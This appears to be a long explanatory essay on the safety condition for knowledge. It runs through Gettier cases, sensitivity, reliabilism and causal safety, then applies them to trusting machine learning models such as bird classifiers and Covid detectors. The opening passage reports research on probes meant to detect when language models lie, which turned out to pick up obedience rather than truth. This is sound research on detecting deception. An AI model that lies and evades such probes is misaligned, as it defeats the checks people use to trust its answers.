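On the obedience test, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, and the exception ranked every pair in the wrong order on the private-belief test. These probes had evidently learned to detect compliance at least as much as truth. The new probe did better because its training data included cases where the obedient answer was false. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that other confusions remain. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was almost perfect on all three special tests but scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character instructions.

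The new probe learned from elementary facts, such as which country a city is in. Its training data separate truth from obedience, but a competent evaluator would judge such facts correctly. The probe could therefore have learned to detect what a well-informed person would accept and still have passed these tests.

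## The safety condition on knowledge

Bertrand Russell introduced the example of a man who gets the right time from a stopped clock in 1948, to show that a true belief isn't always knowledge. In the version philosophers now use, the clock stopped at 8:22 last night and the man looks at it at 8:22 this morning. He has a good reason for his belief, so even a true belief held for a good reason can fall short of knowledge.

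Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) made this point famous. Gettier attacked a definition that many philosophers had accepted in some form: a person $S$ knows a proposition $P$ exactly when $P$ is true, $S$ believes $P$, and $S$ is justified in believing $P$. In one of his examples, Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a certain job, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is justified and true, but it is true because of the coins in his own pocket, and he doesn't know how many those are (Gettier, reprinted in Futility Closet's *The Gettier Problem*, 2011).

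Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, almost all epistemologists agree that the people in them lack knowledge. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard attributes this to *veritic luck*, meaning that the belief is true only by luck, given how the person came to hold it. Some other kinds of luck, such as happening to overhear a piece of news, don't prevent knowledge.

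### Reliability, sensitivity and safety

One way to exclude luck is to ask how often a method produces true beliefs, as reliabilists do when they judge whether a belief is justified. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman developed *reliabilism* in the 1970s. On this theory, a belief can be justified even if the believer can't explain why the method works. A method $M$ is *globally reliable* if the share of true beliefs among all those it produces reaches some threshold $r$:

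$\frac{\text{true beliefs produced by } M}{\text{all beliefs produced by } M} \geq r$

It is *locally reliable* for a proposition if it meets the same standard for beliefs in that proposition alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* reports that Goldman required both for knowledge.

Reliability doesn't rule out veritic luck. Reading clocks is a reliable way to tell the time, and the man in Russell's example was reading a clock. One could describe his method more narrowly as reading this stopped clock, which gives the right time for only two minutes a day. But how narrowly to describe a method is a hard question, which philosophers call the generality problem.

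In 1981 the American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed looking instead at what the person would have believed if the facts had been different. His *sensitivity* condition is that $S$ knows $P$ by method $M$ only if, were $P$ false, $S$ would not believe $P$ by $M$:

$\neg P \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; \neg B_M(P)$

Here $B_M(P)$ means that $S$ believes $P$ by method $M$, and the boxed arrow means "if the left side were true, the right side would be true". Philosophers usually interpret such statements in terms of *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could have been. Some are closer to the actual world than others, meaning more similar to it. A belief is sensitive if, in the closest world where it is false, the person doesn't hold it by the same method. The man with the stopped clock fails this test, because he would still have believed that it was 8:22 if he had looked at 8:25.

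Sensitivity excludes some beliefs that seem to be knowledge. *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* (Pritchard, 2012) discusses an example from Ernest Sosa. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute and a few minutes later believes that it is in the basement. The chute works well and the bag is there, so he seems to know this. But if the bag had got stuck on the third floor, he would still have believed it was in the basement.

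The *safety condition* starts from the belief. It considers the nearby worlds in which the person holds the belief by the same method, and requires it to be true in all of them. Write $w$ for the actual world and $N(w)$ for the worlds near it, including $w$ itself. $S$'s belief in $P$ by method $M$ is safe if:

for every $v \in N(w)$: if $S$ believes $P$ by $M$ in $v$, then $P$ is true in $v$.

A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. The man's belief based on the stopped clock is unsafe, because he could easily have looked a few minutes earlier or later. Smith's belief about the coins is unsafe too, because he could easily have had nine coins in his pocket. Ernie's belief is safe if the chute is in good order. If the bag almost caught on a snag on its way down, his belief is unsafe, but Pritchard notes that nobody is tempted to say he knows in that case.

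Sensitivity ("if not $P$, then no belief") and safety ("if belief, then $P$") are different conditions, although they can look equivalent. Statements about what would have happened can't be reversed in this way. In an example from the American philosopher David Lewis, Olga would still have gone to a party if Boris had gone. The reversed statement, that Boris would have stayed away if Olga had stayed away, is false, because he would have gone if she hadn't.

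A belief can also be sensitive without being safe. In an example of Goldman's, Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer that happens to give the correct reading, 38°C. In the closest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her actual belief is sensitive. But it is not safe, because in other nearby worlds she reads the thermometer and forms a false belief.

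Nozick's sensitivity test also has the odd consequence that people can know that they have hands but not that they aren't handless brains in vats with artificially produced experiences, even though having hands implies not being a handless brain. They can't know the second because a brain in a vat would also believe that it wasn't one. Nozick accepted this result. The safety condition allows people to know both, as long as they aren't brains in vats in any nearby world, though a sceptic may ask what entitles them to assume that.

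Sosa, Pritchard and the British philosopher Timothy Williamson are the best-known defenders of safety, but they have differed over how much error it allows. For Sosa and Williamson, one false belief in a nearby world makes the actual belief unsafe, as in the formula above. Pritchard has allowed a few false beliefs in nearby worlds, provided there are none in the closest ones.

### Keeping the method the same

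Nozick used the example of a grandmother to show why conditions like these must mention the method by which a belief is formed. She sees her grandson, who is well, and so believes that he is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her that he was fine, and she would have believed them. If he could easily have been ill, there are nearby worlds in which she falsely believes that he is well. But in those worlds she relies on what her family says, so those worlds don't count against a belief that she formed by looking at him.

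Worlds in which the person forms no belief don't count against safety either. Someone who sees a car coming might easily have been watching a squirrel instead and missed the car, but this doesn't make their belief that it's coming unsafe.

A description of the method must not include the truth of the belief. Bogardus (2012) warns in *Knowledge Under Threat* that if we consider only situations in which a person believes it is 8:22 when it is 8:22, every true belief counts as safe, including the belief of the man with the stopped clock. Safety depends on what false beliefs the method could easily have produced in the circumstances.

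### Barns, lottery tickets and buses

Barney is driving through an area where most of the things that look like barns are façades, but he doesn't know this. He looks at one of the few real barns and believes that it is a barn. He is really seeing a barn, and his eyesight is good, but his belief is unsafe because he could easily have looked at a façade and mistaken it for a barn. Goldman published this example in 1976 and credited it to Carl Ginet.

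Barney's belief is also insensitive if a façade would otherwise have stood there, because it would have fooled him, but not if the field would otherwise have been empty, because then he would not have believed that there was a barn. The case supports safety less strongly than textbooks suggest, because their verdict that Barney doesn't know is disputed. Sosa thinks that Barney does know, and a 2016 experiment by Horvath and Wiegmann, cited in Grundmann's *Saving safety from counterexamples* (2020), suggests that most expert epistemologists don't share the textbook view.

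Lotteries show that a high probability of being right isn't enough for knowledge. Lottie has a ticket in a large, fair lottery. The draw has taken place but she hasn't heard the result, and she concludes from the odds alone that her ticket has lost. She is right, but she doesn't seem to know that the ticket lost. If she had read the result in a reliable newspaper, she would know, even though newspapers misprint results more often than any given ticket wins a national lottery.

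According to Pritchard, the difference is how much would have to change for her to be wrong. Her ticket would have won if just a few balls had fallen differently, whereas a reliable newspaper would have printed the wrong result only if something had gone wrong in a process designed to prevent such errors. Pritchard cites psychological research in which people rated one event as riskier than another when it seemed closer to happening, even when they knew it was no more probable. These findings suggest that people judge luck partly by closeness, but they don't establish that knowledge depends on it.

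In the Blue Bus case, a bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence about whose bus it was is that the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in the city. Even if a Blue Bus was responsible, nobody can know this from the percentage alone. The safety condition can explain this only if another company's bus could easily have caused the crash. But as Vandenburgh points out in *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge*, no other company may have had a bus nearby. The belief that a Blue Bus was responsible would then be safe, even though the evidence for it is no better.

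The table compares the three conditions on these cases, with each method described broadly, for example as "reading a clock".

| Belief | Reliable method? | Sensitive? | Safe? | Knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, from a stopped clock | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rubbish is in the basement | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Temperature, from Mary's thermometer | No | Yes | No | No |
| Real barn among façades | Yes | Depends on what else could have stood there | No | Disputed |
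| Ticket lost, from the odds | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ticket lost, from a newspaper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blue Bus caused the crash | Right 80% of the time | No | Depends on which buses were near | No |

### Truths that could not have been false

The formula for safety doesn't rule out lucky beliefs in propositions that are true in every possible world. Mathema uses a calculator to multiply 12 by 13 and gets 156. Unknown to her, the calculator is broken and produces answers at random. Since 12 × 13 = 156 could not have been false, there is no nearby world in which she believes it falsely, so her belief counts as safe even though it isn't knowledge.

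Pritchard's repair is to count other beliefs that the same method could easily have produced. The calculator might have shown 165, and Mathema would then have believed something false. With this change, the condition becomes:

for every $v \in N(w)$ and every proposition $Q$: if $S$ believes $Q$ by $M$ in $v$, then $Q$ is true in $v$.

The same difficulty arises outside mathematics. Suppose Barney points at the real barn and thinks "that is a barn". That building could hardly have been a façade, so his belief is safe on the first formula. It is unsafe on the wider formula, because he could easily have pointed at a façade and formed a different, false belief in the same words.

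The wider formula also answers part of Vandenburgh's objection about the buses. Someone who blames the Blue Bus Company because of its market share could easily have drawn the same conclusion about another crash, on a street where other companies operate. If that counts as using the same method, the belief is unsafe even when no other bus was near the actual crash.

But counting every proposition excludes too much. Grundmann, who defends a version of this formula, describes someone who sees a real cup on a table where a fake spoon might easily have been lying. They could easily have formed a false belief about a spoon, but they still seem to know the cup is there. Williamson counts only false beliefs in *similar* propositions formed on a similar basis, which may exclude the belief about the spoon but leaves open how similar the propositions must be. If the standard is too loose, the person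 does not count as knowing about the cup, and if it is so strict that only the actual belief counts, Mathema counts as knowing her sum.

### Knowledge that was almost a mistake

Some philosophers argue that people can know things even when their beliefs aren't safe. In Juan Comesaña's 2005 example, Andy is giving a Halloween party in a hard-to-find house. He hires Judy to stand at a crossroads and tell everyone that the party is down the left road. Andy doesn't want Michael to come, so if Judy sees Michael, she is to give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house down the right road. A guest seriously considers dressing up as Michael but decides against it at the last moment. Judy tells him that the party is down the left road, and it is. Comesaña holds that the guest knows where the party is, although he could easily have believed the same thing on the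 same basis and been wrong.

Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh had published a similar case in 2004. A woman who has just won the lottery is standing beside someone with a glass of water. If she had lost, she would have put a tasteless poison in the water. The person drinks the water, correctly believes that it is pure, and seems to know this, although the belief would have been false if a few lottery balls had fallen differently.

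Bogardus replies that in both cases the danger had passed before the person formed the belief. He compares this person to someone who finds a gas mask just as poisonous gas starts to enter the room, and who came close to dying but can breathe safely once the mask is on. Likewise, once the guest had decided against the disguise, asking Judy for directions could no longer mislead him.

Bogardus then offers a counterexample in which the danger hasn't passed. Smith has the world's most accurate clock in her office. A radioactive isotope near the clock may decay at any moment, and when it does, the clock will freeze at 8:22. Smith always arrives between 8:20 and 8:25. Today she walks in at 8:22, looks at the clock and believes that it is 8:22. The isotope hasn't decayed, so the clock is still working. Bogardus thinks that she knows the time. But she could easily have arrived at 8:24 and found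 the clock frozen at 8:22, so her belief is unsafe.

Broncano-Berrocal, in *Is Safety in Danger?*, replies that a believer's method should be defined partly by facts outside the believer's head. On one such view, reading a working clock is a different method from reading a frozen one. The worlds in which the isotope has decayed then no longer count, just as the worlds in which the family lies don't count in the grandmother case, so Smith's belief is safe. Bogardus and Marxen (2013), in *Yes, Safety is in Danger*, answer that this defence has several implausible consequences.

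A defender of safety could choose whatever description of the method gives the desired verdict. If reading a working clock can be a method, it is not clear why looking at a real barn can't be one, which would make Barney's belief safe. Grundmann accepts that methods can include outside conditions, but only if there is an independent reason to include them. In his example, a clock works for only one minute a day. Someone who happens to look during that minute doesn't gain knowledge, because people who read clocks intend to rely on ones that work all the time, not just when they look.

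Grundmann also denies that it matters whether the danger has passed. If the method is the only thing that has to stay the same, we have no reason to hold the guest's decision about the disguise fixed. On that view Comesaña's example can't be dismissed as easily as Bogardus thinks. A defender of safety has to find some other reason why the guest's belief is safe, or deny that he knows where the party is.

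### A thermometer that is never wrong

Even if all knowledge is safe, a safe belief might not be knowledge. In an example of Pritchard's, Temp checks a room's temperature by looking at a thermometer. The thermometer is broken and its reading fluctuates at random. But someone hidden in the room controls the heating and, whenever Temp looks, makes the temperature match the reading. His beliefs are always true, so they are reliable, sensitive and safe, even on the wider formula.

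Most people would still say that Temp doesn't know the temperature. Pritchard's explanation is that the match runs in the wrong direction. Normally, when someone knows the temperature, their belief responds to it, but here the temperature responds to the thermometer. A condition that only compares beliefs with facts across possible worlds can't be used to distinguish these cases, because the beliefs match the facts in both.

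Pritchard once held that a true belief is knowledge if it is safe. Carter's *A Problem for Pritchard’s Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* describes how Pritchard abandoned that view and added an *ability condition*. On the new account, $S$ knows $P$ exactly when $S$'s belief in $P$ is both true and safe, and this is to a significant degree due to $S$'s cognitive abilities. These abilities must be reliable and fit with the person's other ways of forming beliefs. Temp fails the ability condition because the hidden helper deserves the credit. Barney meets it because he uses his eyesight to recognise a real barn, but his belief is unsafe.

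The phrase "to a significant degree" matters because people learn so much from others. Jenny arrives in an unfamiliar city and asks the first person she meets for directions. That person knows the way, and Jenny believes the answer. She uses some ability, since she would not have asked an obvious tourist or trusted an evasive answer, but most of the credit belongs to her informant. A theory that required her own abilities to be the main explanation of her true belief would imply that she doesn't know the way, which few philosophers accept.

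To explain why knowledge might have two conditions, Pritchard asks what the concept is for. He follows Edward Craig, who suggested that people first needed it to pick out good informants. A good informant may be someone with a reliable ability or someone whose word others can rely on, and a person can meet one description without meeting the other. Pritchard imagines a man who thinks he is clairvoyant and whose powerful wife secretly fixes horse races to match his predictions. Anyone who knows about the arrangement can safely bet on his tips, although he has no ability to foresee the results and doesn't know who will win.

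This is a story about how the concept could have developed, but there is no historical evidence that it did so. The ability condition was added to guarantee the right direction of fit between belief and fact, and it may still fail to do that, as Broncano-Berrocal (2014) argues in *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology*.

### Which worlds are nearby

People who accept the safety condition can still disagree about whether someone knows something, because they can disagree about which worlds are nearby. If all the façades in Barney's case were too far away for him to have reached, for example, some would say that he couldn't easily have been wrong, and others that he was still lucky to be where he was.

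One proposal measures nearness by probability. A world in which a belief is false counts as nearby if the belief had a high chance of turning out false. But small risks add up. Suppose someone has 100 beliefs about the future, each with an independent 1% chance of being false. The chance that all of them are true is only about 37%. On this proposal, the person could know each of the 100 things but not know that they are all true, even after correctly inferring it. And if a low probability were enough to make a world distant, Lottie would know that her ticket had lost.

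Williamson therefore separates safety from probability. He argues from the ordinary meaning of the word. If you are safe from being shot by each person who might shoot you, you are safe from being shot. This would not follow if "safe" meant "at small risk", since many small risks can add up to a large one. But he offers no independent way to measure closeness. To decide whether a case of error is close enough to rule out knowledge, we have to rely on our judgement about whether the person knows. Bogardus objects that this makes counterexamples impossible. According to 3:16 AM's *John Hawthorne maps out Williamsonian safety conditions in epistemology*, safety may illuminate the structure of knowledge without being very informative, because so little is said about closeness.

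Bogardus suggests judging how close a possible world is by starting with ordinary judgements about what would have happened. Most people accept that if Richard Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. A world with a nuclear war differs enormously from the actual one, so these judgements can't depend on a count of differences. Grundmann applies this to the Halloween party. The guest would have been wrong only if he had worn the disguise, Judy had phoned Andy, and Andy had moved the party, but the disguise alone would have led to the other two. The world in which he is wrong may therefore be closer than the number of differences suggests. This still leaves open how distant a world must be before an error in it no longer counts against knowledge.

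### Looking for errors in the causal chain

Vandenburgh proposes replacing nearness with the causes that connect a person's evidence to the fact. He starts with an example from Roderick Chisholm. Someone sees what looks like a sheep in a field and believes there is a sheep there. They are actually looking at a rock, but there is a real sheep out of sight elsewhere in the field. This is a Gettier case, but if the land around the field is so barren that the sheep could not have wandered off, there may be no nearby world without a sheep in the field, and the belief is then safe on the first formula.

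To analyse the case, let $F$ mean that there is a sheep in the field and $A$ that something looks like a sheep to the observer. Two things can go wrong. Something other than a sheep may cause the appearance ($U$), or something may prevent a sheep from being seen ($H$). The variables are related by a rule, in which $\land$ means "and", $\lor$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not":

$A = (F \land \neg H) \lor U$

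There is an appearance of a sheep if there is a sheep and nothing hides it, or if something else causes the appearance.

| Case | Sheep in the field ($F$) | Sheep hidden ($H$) | Something else looks like a sheep ($U$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sighting | Yes | No | No |
| Gettier case | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plain mistake | No | No | Yes |

Vandenburgh's rule is that one may ignore a possible error only if it is improbable given the evidence and didn't actually occur. All other possibilities are *causally relevant*. A belief in $P$ on evidence $E$ is *causally safe* if $P$ is true in every causally relevant world in which $E$ is true. More exactly, let $\pi$ be the threshold below which a probability is negligible. A world $v$ is causally relevant to the actual world $w$ if each error variable $U_i$ has a value $u_i$ in $v$ that meets one of two conditions:

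$\Pr(U_i = u_i \mid E) > \pi \quad \text{or} \quad U_i = u_i \text{ in } w$

In the ordinary sighting, both errors are improbable and neither occurred, so they can be set aside. Only a sheep can then explain the appearance, and the belief is causally safe. In the Gettier case, something other than a sheep did cause the appearance, so that error cannot be set aside. The plain mistake is then a relevant possibility, and the belief is not causally safe, however barren the surrounding land is.

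The rule also gives the verdict Comesaña wanted about the Halloween party. People rarely move a party after telling guests where it is, and nobody moved this one, so the guest's belief is causally safe even though Andy nearly moved the party. Temp's beliefs are not causally safe, because something other than the temperature caused the thermometer's reading. Pritchard added an ability condition to deal with Temp, but Vandenburgh gets the same result from the causal condition alone.

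The rule allows one to ignore only errors in the causal links, which explains the lottery and bus cases. The winning number is an independent fact rather than an error of this kind, and Lottie has no evidence caused by it, so every possible winning number remains relevant. Likewise, the Blue Bus Company's market share isn't an effect of who caused the crash, whereas a witness's report would be. Vandenburgh accepts that someone could know that a Blue Bus was responsible from the report of a witness who is right about 80% of the time.

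That last verdict depends on a generous threshold. If the witness is wrong about one time in five, $\pi$ must be at least 20% for the error to count as negligible. The rule also applies the threshold to each error separately. Vandenburgh gives the example of 50 people who say they will come to a party, each with a 10% chance of not turning up. If that chance counts as negligible and they all come, the host's belief that all 50 would come is causally safe, although its probability was only about 0.5%.

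The probabilities also depend on which cases one counts. Vandenburgh prefers to count how often errors occur in the person's surroundings. Most of the things near Barney that look like barns are façades, so his belief is not causally safe. Suppose instead that a man's enemy always sets the man's clock to 8:22, except that when it really is 8:22 there is a 1 in 100 chance that the enemy leaves it alone. One morning the enemy does leave it alone, and the man looks at the clock and correctly believes that it is 8:22. Vandenburgh thinks the man knows the time, because most clocks in the area are accurate. If one counted only the mornings when this man looks at this clock at 8:22, the probability of interference would be 99%, and his belief would not be causally safe.

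Causal safety therefore requires us to decide which causes to include and which cases to count, instead of which worlds are nearby. These questions are easier to investigate, since we can find out how often clocks stop or parties move. But we still have to choose the population of cases, and whether someone counts as knowing can depend on that choice. If the enemy had tampered with most of the clocks in town, counting local clocks would imply that the man didn't know the time, even though his own clock was working as before.

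## Whether a trained model's answer could easily have been wrong

Suppose a model correctly labels a photograph of a gull on the sea. Philosophers call its answer safe if the model would not easily have output "gull" for something that wasn't a gull. Vandenburgh argues that people should trust a model only if its answers are safe, and that even a very accurate model's answers may not be. Other philosophers think that a model's reliability can be enough reason to rely on it.

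### From trust to safety

Vandenburgh's argument has four premises:

1. Trusting a model means treating its output as sufficient for belief, without further inquiry.
2. People should believe something in this way only if they are in a position to know it.
3. Knowledge requires a safe belief.
4. A model that relies on the wrong feature can be highly reliable and still give unsafe answers.

It follows that some highly reliable models don't deserve trust.

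This definition of trust doesn't cover a doctor who weighs a model's output alongside an examination of the patient. It also leaves out the moral side of trust. If a hospital designed a system to maximise its profits, patients could have reasons to distrust it even if its diagnoses happened to be sound.

The claim that trust requires knowledge comes from a debate about when people may believe something or act on it. In the Blue Bus case, a bus causes a crash, and one company's 80% share of the buses seems too weak a basis for closing the investigation or punishing the company. A common explanation is that nobody knows from the percentage who caused the crash, and Vandenburgh applies the same explanation to models. People do often act sensibly without knowledge, as when they take an umbrella because the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, but they are then relying on a probability and not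 on the statement that it will rain. The argument is therefore strongest when a model outputs "Covid" and its users treat the matter as settled, and weaker when the model outputs a well-founded probability.

The premise that knowledge requires safety is also disputed. Vandenburgh himself rejects it in his paper on causal safety, partly because of counterexamples like the Halloween party. In *Machine Learning and Knowledge* he mostly uses the ordinary safety condition, but he says in a note that the causal version fits the problem of wrong features especially well.

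Two users may have identical test reports, just as the nesting and counting models have identical scores, even though only one user's model gives safe answers. On Vandenburgh's view, only that user can gain knowledge from their model.

### Reliability in the setting of use

The main rival view is *computational reliabilism*, which Durán and Formanek developed in *Grounds for trust* (2018) for computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to check. They adapt Goldman's reliabilism, so that a person's belief about a simulation's results is justified if they hold it because of the simulation and the simulation is reliable. In an example they borrow from Goldman, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, while a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. People can benefit from the machine's reliability without knowing how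 it works.

Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Verification checks that the program correctly carries out the mathematics behind it, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis looks for results on which several differently built models agree.
- A history of use shows where similar methods have succeeded and failed.
- Experts contribute their knowledge of the subject and of the software.

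Durán and Formanek, unlike Goldman, require researchers who vouch for a simulation to have reasons for thinking it reliable, so the researchers need evidence that people can produce and discuss.

Computational reliabilism is a theory of justified belief, so it doesn't contradict Vandenburgh's claims about knowledge. The disagreement is over whether justified belief is enough for trust. In a cautious statement of the reliabilist position, *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) says that a reliable process gives people reasons to use its outputs in deciding what to do, but that further evidence could override those reasons.

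Reliabilists don't think a high test score is enough to justify believing a model's answer. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025), which extends reliabilism to machine learning, gives the example of a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 ID photographs to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. It achieved an AUROC of 0.954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result was not due to memorisation. Durán argues that no score could justify believing someone is a criminal on the basis of their facial features, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances.

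This reply leaves it unclear whether, in Durán's theory, a connection with accepted science is only evidence of reliability or a separate requirement. Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time. If the connection is only evidence, the problem with the face classifier is that it might not stay accurate on other photographs, which Durán also suspects. If the connection is a separate requirement, a classifier without it would not justify belief in its outputs, even if it stayed accurate on every population. Durán would then be close to Vandenburgh's view that a model has to give the right answer for the right reason.

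Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, raise the further difficulty that the history of use and the judgement of experts are good evidence only in a field with settled standards for using such tools. When models are introduced in criminal justice or medicine, people often disagree about what those standards should be. Judges, for example, disagree about how much weight to give an algorithm's estimate of risk.

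A reliabilist must also specify the cases over which to measure reliability. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, points out that virtually every model is unreliable if all possible inputs count. Most possible images are meaningless static, and classifiers can fail even on realistic ones. When researchers rotated familiar vehicles into many poses, an image classifier got 97% of the poses wrong and labelled an overturned fire truck a bobsled.

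Buijsman therefore proposes to assess reliability only over inputs similar to the actual one, and only in cases where the model's output or the correct answer has similar content. The model must also be reliable there for a non-accidental reason, such as having trained on cases of that kind. One system that classified faces by gender was about 99% accurate for white men but only 65.3% accurate for its worst group. On Buijsman's view, a user could be justified in believing its answer about one face but not about another. His proposal resembles the safety condition, as he notes, but it allows some errors in nearby cases, whereas Williamson's version of safety allows none.

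### Gulls and warblers

Vandenburgh illustrates his fourth premise with models that tell gulls from warblers. Photographs of gulls usually show water and photographs of warblers usually show land, so a model could do well by looking only at the background. Some invented numbers make the comparison exact. Suppose 2,000 photographs are divided as follows:

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Gulls | 950 | 50 |
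| Warblers | 50 | 950 |

The background model outputs "gull" whenever there is water and "warbler" whenever there is land. It gets 950 gulls and 950 warblers right, so it is 95% accurate. The bird model uses only the bird and misclassifies a random 5% of photographs, whatever the background. It is also 95% accurate, so a held-out test gives no reason to prefer either model.

If someone edits a photograph of a gull on water that both models labelled correctly, replacing the gull with a warbler but keeping the water, the background model still outputs "gull". It makes this mistake every time. The bird model outputs "warbler" for 95% of such edits.

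The models also perform differently at a lakeside reserve where half the warblers are by the water. Out of 1,000 gulls and 1,000 warblers, the background model gets 950 gulls and 500 warblers right, so its accuracy falls to 72.5%, while the bird model's stays at 95%.

Vandenburgh concludes that a model like the background model gives unsafe answers. The bird model's answers may also be unsafe. If its errors are truly random, any photograph could have been among the 5% it gets wrong, so even its correct answers are unsafe on the strict version of the condition. They are safe if the errors have a cause that is absent from the photograph in question, for example if the model fails only on blurred images and this one is sharp. They are also safe if the condition allows a small share of errors.

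The background model's answers are unsafe only if a warbler on water counts as a nearby possibility. In the usual setting, each model outputs "gull" 1,000 times and is wrong 50 times. If we take the nearby cases to be other photographs from that setting, we have no reason to call one model's answers safer than the other's.

| Cases that count as nearby | Background model wrong | Bird model wrong |
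|---|---|---|
| A warbler in the gull's place on the water | 100% | 5% |
| Outputs of "gull" in the usual setting | 5% | 5% |
| Outputs of "gull" at the lakeside reserve | 34.5% | 5% |

Vandenburgh acknowledges in a note that animals and backgrounds are not independent. One reason he gives for treating them as independent anyway is that people can change either without changing the other. But the fact that someone could put a warbler by the water doesn't show that a warbler could easily have been there.

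Causal safety gives a clearer result. It lets us ignore a possible error only if the error is improbable and didn't actually occur. When the background model correctly labels the gull, the water alone produces the output. That error in the causal chain did occur, so the answer is not causally safe, however rarely warblers visit water. When the bird model is right, the gull produces the output, so we can ignore the possibility of a random mistake if 5% counts as negligible.

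As long as warblers stay on land, the background model works as well as the bird model. But someone who knows that the bird model ignores the background can expect it to remain 95% accurate at the lakeside. They can't expect this of the background model just because it has the same score.

### Distance between images

Anyone who calls an answer safe has to specify what may vary. Similarly, Grote and colleagues say that a developer who calls a model *robust*, meaning that its performance is stable under some change, has to name the change, judge how much of it to expect, and decide how much loss of accuracy is acceptable given the consequences of errors. In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, Hornischer (2026) uses methods that philosophers and logicians developed for belief and knowledge to make such notions precise.

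For images, it is tempting to measure nearness by comparing pixels. If $I_i$ and $I'_i$ are the brightness of pixel $i$ in two images with $n$ pixels each, the average difference is:

$d(I, I') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |I_i - I'_i|$

One could then count an image as nearby if this distance is below some small number. Vandenburgh gives two reasons why this doesn't work. A patient could easily have stood a few centimetres to the left, but this would shift the whole picture and may change many pixels. In the extreme case of alternating black and white pixels, a shift of one pixel changes every pixel by the maximum amount.

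Conversely, two very different situations can produce the same image. Suppose that in one, a patient has Covid, and in the other, the patient is healthy but someone has hacked the hospital's records and altered the X-ray to look exactly like the first. The distance between the images is zero, but a lot would have had to be different for the hacking to happen.

Buijsman also uses a distance between inputs, but restricts it to plausible changes. Adding a third eye to a face, for example, doesn't count. This avoids some absurd results, but the distance formula doesn't determine which changes are plausible, so someone still has to judge.

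### The same patient in two hospitals

The nearby cases can also be other cases that occur where people use the model. Vandenburgh imagines a detector that distinguishes Covid patients from healthy people but also labels SARS, another coronavirus disease, as Covid. Suppose it flags every patient with either disease and no healthy patient. In a hospital with 200 Covid patients and one SARS patient, the chance that a flagged patient has SARS is 1 in 201. In a hospital with 200 Covid patients and 100 SARS patients, it is 1 in 3.

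Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility counts as nearby if its probability, given the model's output, is above some threshold $\pi$:

$\Pr(\text{SARS} \mid \text{output "Covid"}) > \pi$

If the threshold is 5%, for example, the output "Covid" is safe in the first hospital and unsafe in the second. A Covid patient who moved between them would have the same X-ray and get the same correct diagnosis, but only the doctors in the first hospital could know the diagnosis from the model. In the second hospital, the patient is like the real barn among façades. Vandenburgh expects a similar problem with news photographs. If enough of those on social media are fabricated, nobody will be able to know from a genuine one alone that the event took place.

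The detector's overall accuracy can hide the problem. If the second hospital also tests 10,000 healthy people, the detector diagnoses 99% of all patients correctly, even though only 67% of its Covid diagnoses are correct. But a reliabilist who follows Buijsman would assess the Covid diagnoses separately and reach the same conclusion as Vandenburgh. The SARS case therefore gives no reason to prefer safety to reliability, but it does show that a test in one hospital can't establish that the detector's diagnoses are safe or reliable in another.

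Durán suggests that an algorithm may be only locally reliable, and cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Despite its reported success in the United States, only a fraction of its recommendations in South Korea and Denmark matched or came close to those of local doctors. A setting can also change over time. Buijsman mentions fraud detectors that treated a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious. Such purchases stopped being a useful sign of fraud when the pandemic changed what people bought.

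### Other training runs

Someone might also count the other models that the same training pipeline could have produced. Suppose half of its runs produce the bird model and half the background model, and the developer gets the bird model. Given a photograph of a warbler on water, this model has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the other runs count as nearby possibilities, the chance of error is 52.5%, because the background model always gets such a photograph wrong. The relevant figure depends on whether the method is to rely on this model or on whatever model the pipeline produces.

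### A model that uses an irrelevant feature and never errs

If a model responds to something irrelevant, it is natural to suspect that its correct answers are lucky. Vandenburgh gives a small example in which this would be a mistake. A model receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, each of which is 0 or 1, and has to report the value of $x$. It calculates

$z = x + 0.3xy$

and outputs 1 if $z$ is greater than 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

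| $x$ | $y$ | $z$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |

The right answer doesn't depend on $y$, but $y$ affects $z$ whenever $x$ is 1. A method that highlights the inputs a model used could therefore reasonably highlight both $x$ and $y$. Yet changing $y$ never changes the output, and the model is right in all four cases, so its answers are safe.

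The answers are safe because the table covers every possible input. Suppose instead that $x$ comes from an imperfect sensor, which sometimes reads 0.45 when the true value is 0. With $y = 0$, $z$ is 0.45 and the model correctly outputs 0, but with $y = 1$, $z$ is 0.585 and the model wrongly outputs 1. The irrelevant feature $y$ now changes the output, although the formula is the same.

Evidence that a model uses an irrelevant feature, such as the saliency maps of the Covid detectors, is therefore a reason to look for errors, but it doesn't prove that any answer is unsafe.

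### Rare attacks

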